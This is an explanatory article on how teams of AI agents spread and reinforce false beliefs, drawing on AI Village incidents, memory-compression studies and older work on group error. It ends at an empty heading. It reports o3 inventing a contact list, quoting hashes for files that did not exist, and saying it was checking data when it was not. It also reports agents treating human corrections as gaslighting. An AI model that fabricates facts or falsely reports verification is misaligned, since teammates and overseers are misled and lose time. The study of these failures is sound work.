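# Error reinforcement and shared false beliefs among cooperating AI agents

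## How teams of AI agents work and how a mistake can become shared

In spring 2025, four AI agents were organising an event together when one of them made up a list of 93 contacts and the other three believed it was real. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that each agent lost more than eight hours as a result.

The list was a hallucination, a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. Models working alone also hallucinate, but in a team, other agents can repeat the statement, write it down and plan around it. A shared false belief is a false claim that several agents state, record or act on as true. Error reinforcement occurs when agents' responses to one another make a mistake more firmly held or more consequential. "Belief" here describes what agents do. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues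 (2026) similarly use words like "planning" to describe patterns of output, without implying a humanlike mind.

### What an agent is

An agent is a language model that takes actions with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, over many steps towards a goal. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues define an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no loop. The model itself only produces output in a set format. The software around it turns that output into a click or a command and feeds the outcome back to the model.

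The model decides what to do based on its training and its context, which is the text and images it can see at that moment. The context has a maximum size, and a few hours of messages and screenshots will fill it. An agent that works for weeks therefore keeps notes in a memory file and rereads them, because it does not otherwise remember earlier sessions.

A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages or share files while working. The agents may be equals, or a manager agent (also called a coordinator or orchestrator) may assign tasks to subordinate agents and review or approve their work. Anthropic tried using a manager agent in a small shop in late 2025.

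### The loop in the AI Village

The AI Village, where the contact list appeared, is a public experiment that the research group AI Digest has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. It began with four agents working two hours a day. By 2026 it had 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each agent has its own computer, a Google account and access to a group chat. The organisers set a goal, such as raising money for charity.

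Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the cycle that every agent follows. A server sends the model a prompt, which opens with a description of its situation, its tools and its current goal. The prompt then gives the agent's memory file, followed by recent chat messages and the agent's own recent actions with its reasoning at the time. The model replies with one action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a chat message. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt.

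After about 40 actions, the server prompts the agent to "consolidate", or write down whatever it chooses to keep. This note goes at the end of the memory file, and a fresh session begins. When the file exceeds a maximum length, the agent has to shorten it, but the software also enforces a minimum length. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) records how the agents discovered this minimum while working on a goal in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut a memory of about 13,500 characters to about 4,000, but the software required at least 7,500.

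On Tuesday, an agent has a few sentences it wrote about Monday's screenshots, but not the screenshots themselves. It can also ask a search tool, which has another model read the full chat transcript for the relevant dates and write an answer. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, found that this searchable record had still not become part of the agents' working memory. The agents also wrote long lessons-learned documents and then rediscovered the same lessons.

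### How a summary loses the doubt

Developers tune memory systems to store less text, which favors cutting words that do not change the answer. Kwon (2026) points out in *Explicit, Not Longer* that hedges, attributions and dates are such words. Kozobarich describes agents in the Village inheriting notes like "I checked the document thoroughly" that no longer recorded any remaining uncertainty. Within a session, an agent can compare such a claim with its action log, but after enough summaries only the conclusion is left. Tekofsky reports a bad case in o3, the OpenAI model that invented the contact list. o3 habitually filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later treated the placeholders as real.

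Kwon (2026) tested the effect directly in *Manufactured Confidence*. When two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, were given a passing remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to "admin", both stored it every time as a plain fact about Alice's access rights, while a control system that kept the original words never did.

Kwon then gave different wordings of the same false claim to agents that decide on access requests. All five models tested wrongly granted 81 per cent of requests when told "Alice's clearance is admin", but only between 0 and 40 per cent when told "Alice is probably an admin". Adding a forged official source to the unhedged claim made no difference, and most models treated "reportedly" much like a plain assertion. The scenarios were small and hand-built, so the direction of the effect matters more than the percentages.

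This can happen without anyone lying. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an admin but lost the role in a session the agent never saw. The stored sentence didn't show how old it was, and the agent granted 69 per cent of requests with one product and 75 per cent with the other.

Many AI systems sometimes store a claim without preserving how reliable its source was. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. They looked for errors such as storing a third party's report that the user lives in Seattle as the same sentence as the user's own statement. Such errors occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the other avoided them only because it stored none of the doubtful claims. On average, the systems left out about three quarters of the doubtful claims and stored roughly two thirds of the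 rest with more authority than the source deserved.

How a doubt is formatted can also affect whether it survives compression. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two versions, one with the doubt in a labelled "certainty" field and the other with the same doubt in brackets after the sentence. A model then compressed each claim, together with seven other notes, into 25 words or fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the labelled doubt 30 per cent of the time and the bracketed doubt 14 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56 and 41 per cent. That word limit is harsh, and under looser ones the strongest model in an earlier round kept the doubt in both versions every time.

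There is also evidence that summarising does less harm than all this suggests. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming and research tasks and forced them to summarise their context at different points. Earlier and more frequent summaries barely changed the scores of the two models with large context windows that summarised often enough to measure the effect. The agents could reread their work on disk. However, on tasks that came with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one rule on average, and about two were gone by the tenth. The rules existed only in the context that the summary replaced. Doubts about a claim usually exist only there too, unless somebody has written them into a file.

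A second agent that reads the conclusion in a chat message or a shared document has even less to go on, because the doubt was never in its context. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that an agent can send the same message whether it was almost evenly split between two options or sure of one. When it was guessing, the recipient takes the guess for an established finding. Handoffs can also weaken instructions. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes summarised handoffs in which an order to stop arrives as a caveat.

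A model is almost certain to repeat a false claim when it has no other source. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), teams of six agents wrote to a common store, and a separate model answered questions using only that store. When the store held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the model repeated the claim in 97 to 99 per cent of tests. This is weak evidence of how credulous models are when they can look elsewhere.

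### Four failures that look alike

Accounts of agent teams often don't distinguish between failures that have different remedies. Suppose an agent planning a concert writes in a shared file that the hall holds 200 people, when the figure in the contract is 120.

A second agent reads the file and orders 200 chairs, passing the error on. The mistake now costs money, but no agent is more confident in the figure than before. To address this problem, Reid and colleagues recommend handoffs in a fixed format, with named fields instead of free text, and a final check of the whole output against the original task.

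Then a third agent asks in the chat whether 200 is right. The second says yes, because it has read the file, and the third records that two other agents have confirmed the number. The wrong number now looks better supported, although all the evidence still comes from the first note. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please whoever it is dealing with, makes this more likely. Reid and colleagues trace it to training models to be agreeable with users, which carries over when the other party is an agent. They suggest collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others' answers.

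That would not help if three agents each misread the same smudged number in a contract as 200 without communicating. Agents running on the same model, or on models with similar training, tend to make mistakes on the same cases. These correlated errors make a unanimous vote much weaker evidence than it looks. Using different models helps to the extent that their errors differ.

A manager agent has the contract in its own files but still approves the order for 200 chairs. The manager did not start the mistake and may not have added to it, but its job was to catch it. It may have relied on the shared note, deferred to a confident subordinate, or misread the contract in the same way. An observer who sees only the approval cannot tell which of these happened.

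### The arithmetic of handoffs

Small losses add up along a chain of agents. Suppose each handoff preserves a fact with probability 0.95, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that the fact survives ten handoffs is then 0.95^10, or about 0.60, and the chance that it survives twenty is about 0.36.

The formula assumes that a fact, once lost, stays lost, which is reasonable for repeated summaries when the agent has nothing else to reread. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that agents in use today summarise their earlier summaries, so each round can only discard more. The formula also assumes that every handoff carries the same, independent risk, but the results of Salle and colleagues suggest otherwise. If every summary kept a rule with the two-thirds probability of the first, only about 2 per cent of the rules would survive ten summaries, but about a third did. Much of the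 loss came at the start, and a rule that survived the first summary was more likely to survive the next. A long chain may therefore lose fewer facts than the formula predicts from the first handoff.

An external check can raise the chance of survival by testing a claim against something other than an agent's word, such as a log, a source document or a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof). If a check at each handoff finds and repairs a share *c* of losses, the chance of surviving ten handoffs becomes (0.95 + 0.05*c*) to the tenth power. Repairing four losses in five brings it to about 0.90, and repairing half brings it to about 0.78. A reviewing agent that only rereads the summary it received repairs none because it has nothing to compare the summary to, so the chance stays at 0.60 however many such reviewers the team adds.

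Kwon's access-control experiments show the same contrast with real models. Labelling the stored claim "unverified" helped some models and had no effect on others. Telling the agents to distrust their memory stopped them from wrongly granting access, but only because they then referred every request to someone else, even when the memory was correct. The three models tested with an authoritative staff directory made no wrong grants and still approved the legitimate requests. The directory was correct by design, however, and the check could have failed if it had been outdated.

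### What field deployments can show

The fullest accounts of shared false beliefs come from running systems like the Village. Tekofsky calls its episodes "existence proofs". If agents once spent days looking for a document that never existed, agents of that kind can make this mistake in ordinary work, without a researcher planting the error. Few laboratory studies run long enough for that to happen.

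The Village is weak evidence of how often this happens. It runs one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so it is hard to tell a habit of the model from an accident of its history. Tekofsky's example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recorded a series of interface errors in its memory and from then on expected the next misclick to be a system fault as well. A fresh copy might never have developed the habit. Binksmith also says that the team can report only a fraction of the agents' output and that much goes unnoticed, and the cases that are published are likely to be the striking ones. Until the summer of 2025, members of the public could also write in the group chat, where they sometimes helped the agents and sometimes trolled them.

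Causes are even harder to establish. To show that the group produced an error, researchers would have to run the same task many times with and without the chat, or with and without shared files. The team has made a few such comparisons. When it repeated a game-playing contest without letting agents share information, each agent stuck with the first game it landed on, whereas in the Village they had copied one another's choices and scored higher. This is evidence that communication changes what agents do, in this case for the better, but it doesn't show how often they form false beliefs. AI Digest has since released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who could at least count such episodes, though the count would describe only one village.

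## What was known about errors in groups and hierarchies before 2025

Mathematicians, economists and psychologists had studied errors in human groups for more than two centuries before anyone had language models work together. They worked out when a group does better than its members and how much error remains. Teams of AI agents meet only some of the conditions in these theories.

### Majority votes and shared causes

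In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be more reliable than any of the people voting. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the modern form of his theorem. In it, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and with enough voters it is almost certain to be right.

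Take five voters who are each wrong with probability 0.2. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of them err, which has probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

If five people each make the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time. If all five always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and four of the votes add nothing. If they all vote the same way in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the majority is wrong about 12.9 per cent of the time.

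Voters can make the same error without communicating, because they may have heard the same lying witness, learned the same faulty method or sat in the same hot room. The smudged contract that three agents misread separately is one such shared cause. Adding voters can then do harm, because Condorcet's voters are usually competent on average but not in every situation they might share. If a misleading document makes each of the five voters wrong with probability 0.6, the majority is wrong 68 per cent of the time, and a larger jury would be wrong more often still.

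A standard formula shows how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding voters. If any two voters' errors have correlation γ, then the vote share of *n* voters varies from case to case as much as that of about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters. This number cannot exceed 1/γ, however many voters are added. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a correlation of 0.1, at which a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

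### Reviewers in series and in parallel

Most organisations make some decisions without a vote, either by passing a proposal up a chain or by letting several people approve proposals on their own authority. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares these two arrangements, which it calls a hierarchy and a polyarchy. Reviewers in its model sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the structure determines how those mistakes combine.

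Suppose each reviewer independently approves a given proposal with probability *f*. A two-level hierarchy, in which both reviewers must approve, accepts the proposal with probability *f*². If approval from either reviewer is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − *f*)². For example, if each reviewer approves 80 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones, the hierarchy accepts 64 per cent of good proposals and 4 per cent of bad ones. When either reviewer can approve, those figures rise to 96 per cent and 36 per cent.

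| Arrangement | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% |
| Hierarchy: both must approve | 64% | 4% |
| Polyarchy: either can approve | 96% | 36% |
| Either arrangement, if the second reviewer copies the first | 80% | 20% |

The hierarchy approves far fewer bad proposals than the polyarchy but rejects more good ones. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common bad proposals are. If 90 out of 100 proposals are bad, the hierarchy approves about 6 good and 4 bad ones, while the polyarchy approves about 10 good and 32 bad ones.

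In a hierarchy of agents, the value of a manager that must approve a subordinate's work depends on the manager judging the work for itself. If the manager accepts the subordinate's judgement without checking it in half of all cases, the share of bad proposals that get through rises from 4 to 12 per cent. If it always does so, the organisation pays for a second review that catches no additional errors. Researchers did not begin measuring how well manager agents contain errors until December 2025.

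Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extended the 1986 model to reviewers whose errors are correlated. They had 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. They used half of the cases to calculate how many approvals a committee should require, given how serious each kind of mistake was, and tested the result on the other half. Compared with a simple majority, this cut the average loss by about 13 per cent when the calculation treated errors as independent and by about 16 per cent when it allowed for correlation. Most of the gain therefore came from taking into account how serious each kind of mistake was.

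In the extended model, a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence of quality than a vote with some dissent. This can happen if reviewers tend to all be wrong together about bad proposals, while their errors on good proposals are more scattered.

### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that copying others can be the sensible choice for each person and still leave everyone with the wrong answer. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new crop, that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private clue, which is right with probability *p*, and can see what everyone earlier chose but not the clues behind those choices.

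Let *p* be 0.8. The first farmer follows her clue. The second can tell from her choice what her clue was. If his own clue matches hers, he makes the same choice, and if it conflicts, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two farmers both plant the crop. This happens 72 per cent of the time when the crop is good and 12 per cent of the time when it is bad, so the third farmer has evidence of 6 to 1 in its favour. If her own clue is negative, that is evidence of 4 to 1 against. The combined odds are still 3 to 2 in favour, so she plants whatever her clue. The fourth farmer therefore learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds as she did and also plants whatever his clue, as does everyone after him. The economists called this an informational cascade.

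If the first two farmers choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. Eventually two in a row agree, which starts a cascade. For *p* = 0.8, the formula in the paper gives a probability of about 14 per cent that the cascade settles on the wrong choice. Even if hundreds of people make the same decision, they are wrong more than twice as often as Condorcet's five independent voters.

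The trouble arises because later farmers see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. If they could also see the clues behind those choices, evidence would accumulate, and enough contrary clues would reverse the trend. When agents in a group chat post only their conclusions, their situation is closer to that of farmers who see only choices. Posting the documents they relied on is closer to sharing the clues.

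The order in which people decide also matters. If the first person's clues are slightly better than everyone else's, the second person defers to the first, and a cascade begins after a single decision. Everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first person were slightly less well informed than the others, because the second would then use their own judgement. By the same logic, a team of AI agents might lose information if its strongest model always answers first.

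Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on the clues of only a few people, however many others have followed. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasionally making new evidence public, with each item no better than one person's clue. With *p* at 0.75 and no public evidence, the group is in the correct cascade by the thousandth person 81 per cent of the time. An average of one public clue per thousand people raises this to 86 per cent, and ten raise it to 98 per cent. An external check could similarly help a team of agents break out of a false cascade, provided every agent receives the result.

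The farmers in this model reason perfectly and gain nothing from agreeing. Real people and language models may copy for worse reasons, so the model shows only that good reasoning by each member is not enough to prevent shared errors. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes a cascade as completely blocking learning, whereas watching others can otherwise pool information efficiently.

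### Facts that only one member knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether people who can talk avoid this trap by telling each other what they know. Groups of four students discussed three imaginary candidates for student body president and chose the best. Of the 16 facts about each candidate, four were unfavourable. Candidate A had eight favourable facts, and the other two had four each.

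In some groups, everyone read all the facts. In the others, each student read all four points against A but only two of the eight in his favour, and no two students read the same two. Together, the four students still had every fact, and the experimenters had warned them that their information might differ. Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice and the facts only one member knows favour the right one.

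Candidate A won in 83 per cent of the 18 groups that had read all the information, but in only 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion did not correct the bias. Among students whose partial facts all leaned towards candidate B, support for B rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent afterwards. After the discussion, they also remembered more of the winner's good points, although most had already read those points.

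Stasser and Titus offered two explanations. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and facts that everyone knows have more chances to come up. In a hypothetical group of four where each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability 0.3, a fact known to all four comes up 76 per cent of the time and a fact known to one comes up 30 per cent.

The psychologists had expected disagreement to help. In 17 of the groups, they divided the facts so that two students would lean towards B and two towards C, but only 12 per cent of these groups chose A. All seven groups that chose A when the facts were divided happened to include at least two students who had preferred him from the start.

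Later research found disagreement more helpful. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary, lists it among the conditions under which people share more of what only they know, along with asking them to recall the relevant facts before the meeting. The 1985 result may be less favorable because the planned disagreement was between two wrong candidates, so neither side had a reason to mention A's strengths. Anthropic gave hidden-profile tasks to agents in August 2026.

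### What catches errors in organisations

Human organisations have all of these problems and have built institutions that limit them. Agent teams have better versions of some of these institutions but lack others unless somebody builds them.

An engineer and an accountant who read the same plan tend to overlook different things because they have different training and careers. A developer can tell one agent to act as an engineer and another as an accountant, but if both run on the same model, they have had the same training. When Li and Hai asked one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers, the errors were almost identical. Taking the majority of three such answers was barely better than taking one.

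Reputation and liability give people a reason to check a claim before they vouch for it. Someone who vouches for a false figure may lose colleagues' trust or their professional licence, or be successfully sued. An AI agent has no licence or savings to lose, and any legal claim falls on the people or companies behind it. Its memory file may not record which colleague misled it. A developer could partly replace reputation by tracking how often each agent's claims turn out to be true and showing the scores to the other agents.

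Concern for reputation can also make decisions less accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a model by the economists Scharfstein and Stein in which a manager tries to look competent by copying the manager who decided before him. AI agents do not have that motive, although sycophancy can produce the same behaviour.

In an audit, somebody from outside compares the accounts with receipts and bank statements. Agent teams are well suited to audits because their software can record every message and action. An auditor could trace a false claim to the minute it first appeared, which is rarely possible in an office, where many conversations go unrecorded. Somebody still has to read the logs, and an agent that does so may miss the same errors as the agents it audits.

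Organisations also try to protect people who disagree, through whistleblower laws or a formal right to object, because subordinates often keep bad news from their superiors and managers soften it on the way up. The space shuttle Challenger disaster killed all seven astronauts aboard in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had argued against launching in the cold. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the officials who made the final decision did not know of the engineers' objections.

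An agent has no promotion at stake, so fear for its career should not keep it quiet. But sycophancy can still make it give way, and its warning can be left out of a summary. Private judgments are easy to get from agents. An operator can collect their answers separately and, unlike a company with its staff, can also start a fresh copy that has never read the group chat or run the same decision a hundred times.

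### The hope that debate would correct errors

In 2023, it looked as if language models might correct each other by talking. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model answer a question separately. Each copy then read the others' answers and reasoning and gave an updated answer. Most tests used three copies and two rounds. In an earlier proposal by Irving and colleagues, models would argue before a human judge, but in this study they had to reach agreement by themselves.

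On arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 67 per cent of the time, a majority vote of separate answers 69 per cent and debate 82 per cent. On school mathematics the figures were 77, 81 and 85 per cent. Each test had only a hundred problems, so the difference between voting and debate is within the margin of error for school mathematics, but not for arithmetic. In some debates, all the copies began with wrong answers and ended with the right one, which is impossible with a vote.

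The 2023 paper already documented the main worry, which is that models sometimes agree on a wrong answer and then confidently confirm it. Most of the debates ended in agreement. The models were "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

Later studies found the gains from debate less dependable. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) lists five studies from 2024 and 2025 in which debate did not consistently beat a single agent. It also cites Choi and colleagues, who traced much of the apparent benefit to the majority vote among the initial answers. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) summarizes the same work as finding that debating and answering separately were about equally accurate once the final answers were combined in the same way. If so, much of the benefit came from the voting effect Condorcet described, and the discussion added little.

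Other researchers studied why models changed their answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents gave up correct answers after reading their peers' incorrect ones. Political science research had found that paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias, so the researchers wrote a reward for correctness into the prompt, but this did not reduce how often agents abandoned correct answers. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that sycophancy between agents ended disagreements before the agents reached the correct answer and could make the group less accurate than a single agent.

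Counting only the correct answers lost in debate overstates the harm, because debate also corrects wrong answers. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) examined 6,925 debates, each among three copies of one model answering a multiple-choice question. In 253 of them, a correct majority turned into a wrong one. Keeping every group's initial majority would have prevented 251 such losses but forfeited 804 corrections. On balance, debate raised the number of correct answers by about eight per hundred questions.

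Models varied widely around this average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, changed answers in debate about equally often, but Claude lost about 2 per cent of its correct majorities and Llama more than 8 per cent. One version of Alibaba's Qwen lost nearly half. Early disagreement could precede either a correction or the loss of a correct majority, so it was a poor signal for when to stop a debate.

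Studies also disagree on whether models get more answers right by debating than by revising alone. In a follow-up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, Li, Liu and Yuen found that debate produced more correct answers than letting each copy revise its own answer in private. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for unguided debate among copies of one model. It attributes the harm from debate to conformity, sensitivity to extra text in the context and failures to form a consensus, in a mix that varied by model. It is too early for a general verdict on debate, but these results show that adding discussion does not reliably remove errors.

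### Different models, same mistakes

Du and colleagues tried replacing the copies with models from different companies. On 20 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, Google's Bard solved 11 alone, and the two together solved 17. How much combining different models can help depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company and of similar size agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys,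 since two good models could both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

Models' errors also coincide on questions that have no listed answers to choose from. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so by the formula for correlated voters, 30 estimates were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

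Li and Hai found a correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families, measured on the judgement behind each vote rather than the vote itself. In their model, the majority of an unlimited number of such reviewers, each right 80 per cent of the time, would still be wrong about 14 per cent of the time. Once they allowed for ability, they found no clear sign that models from the same family made more similar errors, and neither did the study of estimates. Using models from different companies therefore does not reliably provide independent judgements.

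Average correlation can also understate how often a team's models all fail together. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no method of picking among the models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. All 67 models failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of hard mathematics questions, more than twice the share predicted from their pairwise correlations. That 5.2 per cent is only 17 questions, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Combining models rarely beat using the best single one, because even when some model had the right answer, there was usually no way to tell which.

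*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did worse than the best model because models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option.

The same overlap weakens review. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones, sometimes marking their correct answers as wrong.

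## The AI Village's non-existent contact list (spring 2025)

The four agents that believed in the contact list ran on models from three companies: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. They were trying to write a story called *Resonance* and celebrate it in person with 100 people, a goal they had chosen themselves in mid-May 2025.

Finding a venue was mainly o3's job. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, o3 made up a budget and insisted it had a phone. Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email before finding out it cost $7,500. Eventually the organisers told the agents to pick a park. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and Sonnet made a sign-up form and began advertising the event on Twitter.

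### Four days of searching

o3 then brought up a mailing list of 93 people, which did not exist, and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet misread this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". For the next four days, all four agents tried to recover the missing contacts. Several people in the group chat told them repeatedly that the file had never existed, but they kept searching.

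An empty file with the right name could have passed for confirmation that the contact list existed, because it is easy to mistake for a list that has lost its contents. So could the SHA-256 hashes that o3 reported for files that were not there, according to the timeline in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). A SHA-256 hash is a string of characters calculated from a file's contents, which people use to check that two copies are identical, so quoting one implies that somebody has the file. But only an agent that also had the file could have recalculated the hash, so the hashes added no evidence beyond o3's own claim.

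Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, which gave it the addresses of the agents and the Village's help desk. Sonnet's version also had three venue contacts, and o3 later added some local media outlets. After four days, the agents gave up and accepted that the original list had never existed.

Four days at two hours a day is eight hours per agent, which is close to Tekofsky's figure and about a sixth of the 48 hours the agents had for the whole goal. Meanwhile, people had been signing up, and two days before the event Opus opened the form and found eight responses. On 18 June, 23 people came to the park.

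The date of the search is less clear. The timeline, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and marked as possibly inaccurate, places it on 3 June, a week before the agents settled on a park. In the organisers' account, o3 brought up the list after the agents had chosen the park. A 13 June message from Adam Binksmith, the Village's founder, fits the later date better. He told the agents that their form had not lost any responses, and that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". If the earlier date is right, the agents still had false memories about their guests ten days after the search began.

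### The spreadsheet that did exist

Kozobarich describes what sounds like the same incident. Agents hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents interpreted this as gaslighting. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote a history of the Village in which the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

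This was almost certainly a different incident, from August 2025, in which the document was real. Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes how the agents asked the organisers to help find a spreadsheet called the Environment Matrix. The organisers could not find it and thought the agents were hallucinating, while the agents thought the organisers were gaslighting them. o3 had made the spreadsheet but forgotten to name it. Kozobarich does not name the document, but the accusation of gaslighting matches this episode. By contrast, the search for the contact list ended with the agents accepting the correction.

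o3 made the spreadsheet on 15 August, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*. The agents had built an online form for collecting environmental data, but most of them could not type in it, and o3 was recording which browser each of them used. The next week's goal was to play games. o3 instead spent all five days scrolling through its browser history for the spreadsheet, and AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025) records it as still certain on the last day that the entry was just a little further down.

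Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* traces this partly to o3's memory file. o3 had added the new goal but left in its old to-do items about the spreadsheet, which it kept treating as current. Binksmith also concluded that the spreadsheet probably did not exist, because o3 had not found it in five days. The following week, o3 asked the help desk to recover it. According to AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, the administrators replied that it "never existed", and o3 started a replacement for the team to fill in from memory.

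The organisers had good reason to be suspicious after the contact list, but their evidence was weak. A search by name can't find an unnamed file, even if the file exists. Checking every file that o3 created on 15 August would have been a better test. Tekofsky's account is more credible than Kozobarich's because Tekofsky was admitting to a mistake by the Village's own team.

The agents were therefore right that the spreadsheet existed. In June, however, they had just as many memories of searching and the organisers were right, so it would have been a mistake to trust the agents' collective experience over the organisers.

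### Why a search looked like proof

Kozobarich points out that the agents' logs showed only that they had searched for the document and discussed whether it was real. That criticism still holds, even though the document, a spreadsheet, did exist. Agents that believe in a document will search for it whether or not it exists, so their searches are not evidence that it does. The agents needed a record of someone creating or opening it.

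Their memory files made this mistake easy. A note such as "searched Drive for the 93-person list, not found yet" presupposes that the list exists, and each failed search adds another such note. When several agents have these notes, they can look like independent evidence, but they all trace back to one message from o3.

Tekofsky points out that if a person tells Gemini the interface is fine, that correction is one line against the dozens of supposed interface errors in its memory file. The organisers once got Gemini to put an instruction to "assume operator error" at the top of its memory, and its performance improved for a while. But Binksmith reports that the instruction lost its meaning as Gemini repeatedly rewrote the file, and Gemini went back to seeing bugs everywhere.

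In June, the chat was still open to the public, including trolls, so the agents had some reason to distrust the people correcting them. In *The AI Village*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Binksmith explained that nothing distinguished the organisers' messages from anyone else's. At one point, Opus kept a list in its memory of which visitors were helpful and which were untrustworthy. A stranger who said the contact list was imaginary could have been another troll. The open chat does not explain the dispute in August, because by then the chat was closed to the public and the denial came from the help desk the agents had contacted.

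### o3's placeholders

People often use placeholders in drafts, such as a dummy email address, and replace them later, but o3 tended to later treat its own placeholders as real. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* gives the example of o3 getting stuck while creating a Twitter account and proposing a made-up username and password. When agents had to build personal websites, o3 invented a human called Alex Doe for its site. o3 started both tasks with a fresh memory file, so the habit did not come from its history in the Village.

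Summaries can easily drop the fact that a username is made up, just as they drop other caveats. The Village's organisers compared how often different models invented placeholder data and later forgot it was fake. o3 did this often, and they describe it as a habit no other agent had. o3's placeholders were also unusually plausible, which gave the other agents less reason to question them.

Other models also made things up. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was in the Village only briefly that May, said the agents' story was about 4,500 words long without having opened it. Binksmith reprimanded it in the chat, warning that this would confuse the other agents.

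The contact list may also have begun as a placeholder, but the organisers wrote that o3 invented it "for no apparent reason". In the interview, Binksmith suggested another possible cause of o3's false statements. o3 would sometimes write that it was checking data when it was not. In the text that models learn from, such a sentence usually comes before a more accurate answer, so a model may learn to write it without doing the check. This may not matter much in a short conversation with one user, but the other agents in the Village took such statements literally.

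### The vote that Sonnet counted

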